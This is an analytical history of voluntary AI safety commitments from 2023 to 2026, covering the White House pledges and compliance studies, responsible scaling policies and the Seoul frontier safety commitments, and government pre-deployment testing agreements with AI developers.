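The commitments had no penalty for leaving and no escape clause. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This is an odd exit term because the companies don't control when it is met. The White House announced that the commitments were a first step toward binding obligations and that it would pursue legislation, rather than offering the traditional promise of no further rules.

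In return, the companies could expect good publicity and perhaps some influence over the later rules. Ee and O'Brien suggest they could also benefit from the White House's endorsement of information sharing, which could ease researchers' worries that antitrust law might stop rivals from cooperating on safety. Companies also remained free to promise more on their own, as OpenAI did when it pledged 20% of its computing power to safety research.

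### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the information-sharing commitment, the seven signatories agreed to "establish or join" a forum where the sharing could happen. This fitted the plans of four of them, which launched the Frontier Model Forum within days.

The founders gave the Forum a somewhat broader role than the White House text required. Besides identifying best practices, it would help enable independent, standardized evaluations of models. Of the other three signatories, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and Inflection had not joined by the end of that year.

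Signatories outside the Forum later got an easier way to meet the same term when the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, set up a consortium. Every signatory joined it. Membership counted as joining a forum, though it's unclear whether companies shared any information about risks there. Forum members did not formally agree to share information until 2025.

### How the terms spread

On 12 September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI accepted the commitments, with the new scope clause. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the signatories, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to sign.

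Canada also published a voluntary code in 2023, for companies that develop or manage generative AI systems. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government their red-teaming results and how they protected model weights.

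| Text | What it kept from July 2023 | What it added, changed or lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 signatories | All eight commitments | Changed the scope from the industry's best model to each company's own best |
| Apple, 2024 | Essentially the same commitments | Nothing of substance |
| Canada's code, 2023 | Voluntary terms on safety and fairness | Added human oversight, and duties for companies that manage AI systems |
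| G7 code, 2023 | Outside testing, information sharing, weight security, labelling, public reports | Added data protection; lost the individual company signatures |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Red-teaming and weight security | Added legal force, and made companies report to the government |

The G7 code is the most interesting case for influence because it covers most of the same subjects as the White House commitments without copying them. The Biden administration had consulted all six of the other G7 members about the July text, which included a plan to work with allies on an international code. Some of its content very likely carried over. But the G7 governments were also discussing their own text through the Hiroshima Process at the time, and the other members may have shaped the American commitments during the consultations, so it's hard to say who borrowed from whom.

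The G7 code later gained a standard way for companies to report what they had done, which the White House commitments never had. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hosts these reports, and taking part is voluntary. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer to the first question, about how the company classifies risks, directs readers to the voluntary commitments page on its website. A common format makes it easier to find what companies say about themselves, but nobody outside the companies has checked those statements.

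### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applies them to all 16 signatories.

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. The researchers gathered documents up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the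 company's flagship model.

Two researchers scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Disagreement on a quarter of the pairs is high for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the commitments' vague wording.

Companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

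| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | 92% | Companies without audio or image models passed automatically |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
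| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Beneficial uses | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Weight security | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The two figures for weight security differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the detailed score table gives it all three points. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it received full marks, and weight security ranks last in both cases. The same three points explain why Palantir's overall score appears as 36.7% in one place and 47% in another.

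Labelling has the highest score even without the automatic passes. The eight companies that make audio or image models averaged 83.9%. Many of them follow the standards of an industry coalition on content provenance (records of where a file came from), and six of the eight sit on its steering committee. The companies therefore scored highest on a commitment for which the industry already had a standard.

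The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring ended. They think the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

Inflection's score counts against the idea that signing early made companies behave better. Inflection signed in July but never joined the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signatories are the Forum's six members, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the ten companies outside the Forum. Forum membership directly helped with an indicator on sharing information about risks, but one indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points. Most of the gap probably reflects what kind of company joins the Forum, though a single company's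 score can't prove this.

All of these scores measure public evidence, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish anything. They also have good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, since the details could help a thief. So a zero on weight security may mean that a company protects its weights badly, or just that it hasn't disclosed how it protects them.

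Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The team was stricter about unsupported claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof that it rewarded outside reports, but didn't say the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

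The scope clause creates another problem. Judging each company by its flagship model makes sense under the September wording, but some flagships might have been out of scope under the July wording. A July signatory could then lose points for failing to do something it had never promised.

### Did the commitments change anything?

The most common criticism was that the companies had promised to do what they were already doing. Lawyers who read the text in 2023 disagreed about this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes "significant new security testing". But Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* says the companies would already be testing their models before release, and that the commitment gives little detail on what the testing would involve or who would do it. It also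 questions whether the promise to publish reports would make companies reveal more than they wanted to.

The scores from Wang and colleagues suggest that the criticism fits the July companies better than the later ones. Six of the seven July signatories had public evidence of internal red-teaming by the end of 2024, but Nvidia was the only one of the nine later signatories that did. Most of those nine apparently weren't visibly red-teaming when they signed, and signing didn't lead them to show that they had started. Some may have had little to test, because the White House gave the same list to companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models.

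Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so there is no baseline for comparison. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, which summarizes a review by *MIT Technology Review*, reports welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks but says it isn't clear what the commitments changed. Some companies at least felt a need to report back. FedScoop notes that Google published an update on its progress in 2023 and Salesforce later reported better red-teaming and less toxic output from one of its features.

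Defenders can reply that a written list gave outsiders something to measure companies against, whatever the companies would have done without it. Journalists used it this way on the anniversary, when they contacted the first seven signatories and got answers from six. In December 2024, while the Brennan Center, a policy institute, was preparing a report on all the signatories, a researcher emailed Amazon to ask for a statement on its progress. The institute later published the email (Brennan Center, 2025). Wang and colleagues also took their indicators from the text of the commitments and could not have built them without it.

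The list was more useful where its wording was specific. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman says that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Because the list names self-replication, he could point to a specific gap, and Meta had to answer him. Its spokesperson conceded that it didn't test for this specifically but said it did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities.

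He had much less to go on when he assessed bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that excluded problems such as jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards), but the commitment was so loose that he thought even these arguably complied. He was harsher about OpenAI, whose programme excluded issues with its models altogether. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. Their evidence extended five months later than his, which may explain part of the difference, but they were also looking for the minimum that could count as compliance. Because careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same company, the commitment is a poor test of compliance.

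Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role, and come with regular public reports. The White House's 2024 voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse had already moved slightly in this direction, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

Better wording wouldn't solve the problem of rivals that don't sign. Harris (2024), a witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the commitments positive steps but insufficient. He gave the example of Facebook, which voluntarily cut back on viral videos in 2018 and lost ground to TikTok, which didn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and a promise to delay a release would be especially vulnerable to it. The seven companies never promised to delay anything, which may be one reason they could all agree.

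### What survived the repeal

President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the duty to report red-teaming results to the government. The voluntary commitments did not depend on the order, and Wang and colleagues note in the published version of their study that nobody revoked them. By their terms, the commitments should last until regulations replace them, but the companies never specified whose regulations would count, so it is unclear whether a law in one American state would be enough to end them.

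It was less clear whether the companies still felt bound. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about cooperation or responsible AI that didn't answer the question. IBM also argued against mandatory third-party audits.

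Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that he expected much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and the risks of their models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would keep investing in many of the same areas. Both could be right, since a company can keep testing its models but stop telling the public about the tests.

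Anthropic's case shows how confusing this could look from outside. In November 2024 it opened a web page listing 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months (Swift, 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*). By early March 2025 it had taken the 2023 White House commitments off the page, apparently without announcing the change. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal (OODA Loop, *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). The 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse stayed up.

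Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By then, much of the content of those commitments also appeared in other agreements. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic links its outside testing and information sharing to the G7 code and to the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and says the voluntary frameworks overlap considerably.

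## 2023 to 2025: how one company's safety policy became the Seoul commitments

The companies that accepted the White House commitments promised to test their models, but they did not commit to act on the results. Two months later, a small research group and one developer proposed a stricter commitment, under which a developer would decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, and stop if a model reached them before better safeguards were ready. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a version of that commitment in Seoul.

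### The proposal by ARC Evals

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the center checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team became an independent organization, METR, in December 2023.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the team published on 26 September under its old name, explains the idea with an example from biology. Suppose a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen. Its developer would need to be confident that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights and remove the restrictions. Without the first assurance, the developer would have to keep the model from all users, including its own staff. Without the second, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build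 no more models with such capabilities until its security improved.

A good policy, on this account, has five components:

- Limits: the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue.
- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs at its current level.
- Evaluation: the tests that give early warning of a limit.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't catch up quickly.
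- Accountability: ways for others to check that the developer does all this, and to criticize the policy.

ARC Evals hoped the policy would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the worries are premature can accept it because a developer never has to stop if its models never show dangerous capabilities.

The team also saw that a cautious developer might slow down while a careless one rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its limits if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to admit that, so the clause would be hard to use as an excuse.

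METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after readers worried that its proposal could be mistaken for a substitute for regulation, METR edited the proposal to clarify that it was not one.

### Anthropic's first policy

On 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its page, Anthropic (2023) adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

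A model could reach level 3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by succeeding at half of a list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, objected that it is hard to tell how much risk to society this kind of pass mark represents. It argued for limits stated as probabilities instead, such as a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI.

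Each level of Anthropic's policy required containment measures before training could continue and deployment measures before anyone could use the model. At level 3, criminals and terrorists had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and even a state had to face significant expense to do so. Leading experts also had to try, and fail, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this requirement with a commitment merely to perform red-teaming, which is what the White House text contained.

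Anthropic set its tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the next level. If a test gave that warning during training, the company would follow these steps:

1. If the containment measures are ready, switch them on and continue.
2. If they aren't, pause training and find out whether the test was too cautious.
3. If it was too cautious, write new tests, update the policy and continue.
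4. If the model really is close to the next level, wait until that level has a definition and its containment measures are in place.
5. If the model has already passed the level, lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Step 3 left a lot to Anthropic's judgement, since the company could decide that its own alarm was false. Its board had to approve the resulting policy change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, but no independent evaluator had to agree. Anthropic also appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board every quarter, and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

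Anthropic's escape clause was narrower than the one ARC Evals proposed. The company could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. According to a footnote, if another company's model already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

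### The UK government's request

That same September, Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered. Six of them, including red-teaming, weight security and the labelling of AI-generated material, correspond to parts of the White House commitments. The other three were misuse monitoring, controls on training data and "responsible capability scaling", which came first on the list.

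The UK Government described this last practice much as ARC Evals did. According to its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, companies would say in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and what level of dangerous capability would lead them to slow down or pause. The government called this a new framework that several companies were already implementing.

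Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published replies. The companies did not have to adopt a pause to reply, but each had to address the subject publicly, and readers could compare their answers. In its reply on this point, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

The companies published their policies on 27 October, the same day that the UK Government published its paper on good practice. The government later told Parliament that the policies were a response to the paper, which can't be quite right. The companies were answering the September request, though they may also have seen drafts of the paper, since the government had worked on it with companies, academics and campaigners throughout. This makes it hard to say who influenced whom.

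### OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own versions

In its reply to the British request, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It chose not to call this a Responsible Scaling Policy because, it said, a model's capabilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. It added that the Deployment Safety Board it already ran with Microsoft had reviewed GPT-4 and had some features of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI therefore had part of such a policy in place before Anthropic published its own, although the board only decided whether to deploy a model, not whether to train it.

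OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December. It tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each category had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI would score a model before and after applying safeguards.

A model's score after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it. If a model scored "high" on biological weapons without safeguards but "medium" with them, OpenAI could deploy it. If it still scored "high" with safeguards, OpenAI could keep developing it but not deploy it. If it scored "critical" even with safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

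The two companies therefore applied the same idea differently. Anthropic required specific safeguards based on what a model can do, while OpenAI decided whether to proceed based on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI's approach is more flexible, but it depends more on the company correctly judging how well its safeguards work. OpenAI also included persuasion, which was not among the dangers Anthropic used to define level 3.

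OpenAI acknowledged that other organizations had published Responsible Scaling Policies, and it encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. It also described the framework as another way of meeting its White House commitments, although those commitments included nothing like it.

Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, before the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines a later version, which sets a single threshold for most risks, called a "Critical Capability Level", instead of a series of levels. Google DeepMind links the thresholds to security levels that the research institute RAND devised, but it often says only that it "may" apply its safeguards.

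### What the Seoul text kept and what it loosened

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments by 16 companies, including all seven original White House signatories, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted companies that had already published one, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already met this main promise. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments drew inspiration from these three companies' frameworks.

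The table compares the Seoul text with Anthropic's first policy.

| Term | Anthropic, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Two definitions of level 3, one of them a 50% score on a list of tasks | Each company sets its own, explains them and gives examples, with government input "as appropriate" | Left to each company |
| Testing | At fixed intervals during training, and every three months | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Loosened |
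| Safeguards | Stated standards for security and red-teaming at level 3 | Each company explains how it will choose and apply them | Left to each company |
| Halting | Pause training or delay deployment until safeguards are ready | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | Kept, but tied to each company's own thresholds |
| Governance | A named role, quarterly reports to the board, board approval of changes | Internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Loosened |
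| Transparency | Publish test results after deployment where possible | Report publicly on all the commitments, share more with governments, explain the role of outsiders | Widened, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| Changing the terms | Board approval; large loosening only in an emergency | Approaches may change if the company gives its reasons publicly | Loosened |

The promise to halt is the strongest term in the Seoul text. Signatories commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models would stay below them, so a company with very high thresholds could keep this promise without ever halting a model's development or deployment.

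The Seoul commitments allowed companies to set very different thresholds later. xAI's policy sets a limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is at least a hundred times xAI's dollar figure.

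The scope is also narrow. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In the earlier example, where the best model scores 100, a model that scores 80 would again be outside the agreement. A signatory well behind the leaders had to publish a framework but might never have had a model that the commitments covered.

The Seoul commitments go further in some respects than what Anthropic had promised. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. They should also say what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing risks. The governments also gave themselves a role, advising on thresholds and receiving information too sensitive to publish.

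The Seoul text copies most clearly from a different source, the eight White House commitments of July 2023. Before the numbered clauses, the companies affirm a list of current best practices that matches those commitments in order, from red-teaming to helping with "the world's greatest challenges". The list also keeps the cautious wording on information sharing, which the companies again agree only to "work toward". Companies such as Mistral and Zhipu, which never signed the White House commitments, therefore accepted a condensed version of them in Seoul.

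### Who published a framework

The deadline for publishing the frameworks was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Little had changed by September 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks and that another 13 companies had signalled they would do so by February. METR's list dated 8 February 2025 added Amazon, G42 (a company based in Abu Dhabi), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. xAI's framework must have been a draft, because the final version came out that August.

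Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax later joined the original sixteen signatories, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by November 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six companies that failed to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It leaves out IBM and Samsung, the other two signatories without one. The paper doesn't explain why, but they may not count as frontier developers.

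Nobody could penalize a company for missing the deadline. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements spoke for themselves and called the commitments "a historic first".

### What the frameworks contain

The published frameworks have a similar structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their key element as if-then commitments, which ARC Evals had proposed. Companies commonly test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards, then analyse the remaining risk. METR maintains a guide to what the frameworks share, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons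 of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the contents of companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance each counted for a quarter of the overall score. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

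| Company | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

(The higher figures mentioned earlier, such as 49% for Anthropic, are for governance alone.)

These scores are very low, but SaferAI chose a standard it calls aspirational, and it would be surprising if a young industry matched nuclear power. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The scores cover only documents, so a company with careful practices and a vague policy would score badly.

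Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for saying how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. Scores were lower for their policies on when to halt, which is the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. No company scored above 50% on this, and eight scored 25% or less.

Even the four best policies on halting have gaps. OpenAI would stop development at its critical level but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic's wording is firmer about training than about deployment. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might continue if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

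The format of AI developers' safety policies has spread much further than their more demanding terms. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap should be much smaller if developers were copying one another's strongest terms. For example, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, yet eight of the twelve companies score zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

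Anthropic has also weakened at least one of those terms in its own policy. By 2025 the policy allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. A footnote in the 2023 version had ruled this out.

### A parallel set of commitments in China

Chinese companies took a limited part in the Seoul process. Zhipu signed the commitments at the summit, although the Chinese government declined to sign the governments' declaration.

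In late 2024, 17 Chinese developers agreed to separate voluntary commitments, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as a similar initiative. The companies promised to build mechanisms for managing safety and security risks, to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. The last two promises resemble Seoul's clauses on thresholds and on assessing risk across a model's life. But a baseline is a looser idea than a threshold at which risk becomes intolerable. The paper also quotes nothing from the Chinese text that matches Seoul's promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds.

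The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, so at least some people in the industry knew the text well. But promises to set limits and manage risk over a product's lifetime are common in many industries, and Chinese developers could easily have arrived at them without reading the Seoul commitments.

### Did Anthropic's policy shape the others?

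Anthropic has described its policy as a "first-of-its-kind" public commitment. According to another account, ARC Evals and the British government were advising or questioning all the leading companies at the same time, and Anthropic simply published first.

The acknowledgements support the second account of where the idea came from. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its own, and its policy also cites emerging proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. ARC Evals wrote that it was consulting "several parties", and cited a speech by Donelan as one example of others discussing responsible scaling. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, described such policies at the time as a proposal by ARC Evals, with a version that Anthropic had implemented. Anthropic can still claim to have been the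 first developer to publish a complete policy of this kind and bind itself to it.

The Seoul commitments resemble the ARC Evals proposal at least as much as they resemble Anthropic's policy, so their wording alone doesn't show whether they came from that policy. All five components of the proposal have counterparts in the Seoul clauses on thresholds, safeguards, risk assessment, halting and accountability. The commitments lack the features peculiar to Anthropic's version, including the numbered safety levels, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the financial planning for a pause.

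Anthropic's influence is easier to see in other companies' frameworks. OpenAI's measure of severe harm, in the version that SaferAI graded, uses nearly the same two figures as Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe. Naver, a South Korean company, tests its models every three months, as Anthropic first promised to do. Neither match is strong evidence alone, since OpenAI and Anthropic could both have taken their figures from another source, and quarterly testing is not unusual.

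The order of adoption suggests that rivalry moved some companies and government pressure moved others. OpenAI, perhaps Anthropic's closest competitor, published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 before any deadline existed, as we would expect if they were competing for reputation. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had known about the idea at least since the British request in September 2023 and could see Anthropic's policy throughout, but they published only as the Paris deadline approached. Their public acceptance of that deadline is the simpler explanation for the timing, though they might have been waiting to see how the early policies worked in practice.

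The early policies probably had the most influence on the promise to halt. In July 2023, the seven original White House signatories made no promise to delay a model. Ten months later they all signed a text that, at least on paper, could require them to stop a model altogether. In between, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a developer could publish such a promise and carry on with its business. The Seoul text also made the promise much easier to accept, because it let each company set its own limits.

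## 2023 to mid-2026: agreements on outside testing and sharing information

A developer can copy a rival's safety framework by reading it online, but a testing agreement requires an outside partner with the skill to run the tests. The developer has to give that partner access to the model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards off. Both sides also need to keep secrets, because an unreleased model is commercially valuable and a test that finds a dangerous ability may produce instructions for an attack. Agreements to share information have the same requirements, and the partner is usually a competitor.

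In July 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to let independent experts test their models and to work toward sharing information, but they didn't settle who would get access to what. Developers worked that out bit by bit over the next three years, first with governments and then with one another.

### The testing understanding at Bletchley

In November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would test new models together before release. He said companies had agreed to deepen the access they already gave to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

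The text behind the announcement is much vaguer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and nine companies recognize the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledge that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments have an increasing role in seeing that outsiders test models too, before and after release. No company promises to give outside testers a model, and the text does not specify how early they would get one or for how long. The UK government nevertheless presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models are safe.

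A few months later, Politico reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the story, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the British institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

If Politico was right, the companies fell short of what Sunak described, but it is much harder to show that they broke the written text. In that text, governments accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would mean the United States. Google DeepMind, the one company that reportedly gave access, has its headquarters in London. The governments also envisaged sharing results with other countries where a model would be deployed, so Britain could still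 expect to learn something about American models. Politico's account may have been incomplete, because a company quietly testing an unreleased model with a government would have had good reasons not to tell a reporter.

Bletchley's more lasting contribution was probably the British institute. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Without such a body, no government could have taken up an offer of access.

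### Agreements with the US institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, study their risks with the company, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said the evaluations would build on the executive order and on the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. Earlier agreements are rarely cited openly as the basis for later ones.

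The agreements outlasted the order. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the center's main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

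On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. By then, the government had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson called "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The terms in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* differ from the 2024 terms in several ways.

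| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Purpose | Research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security risks, and the state of international AI competition |
| Testers | The US institute, with British help on feedback | CAISI and evaluators from across the US government, with classified testing possible |
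| Result | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Feedback and "voluntary product improvements" |

Some of these differences may only reflect what officials chose to emphasize. For example, developers could have been removing safeguards for the tests since 2024. But the narrower purpose looks like a real change, because the government said it had renegotiated the agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives.

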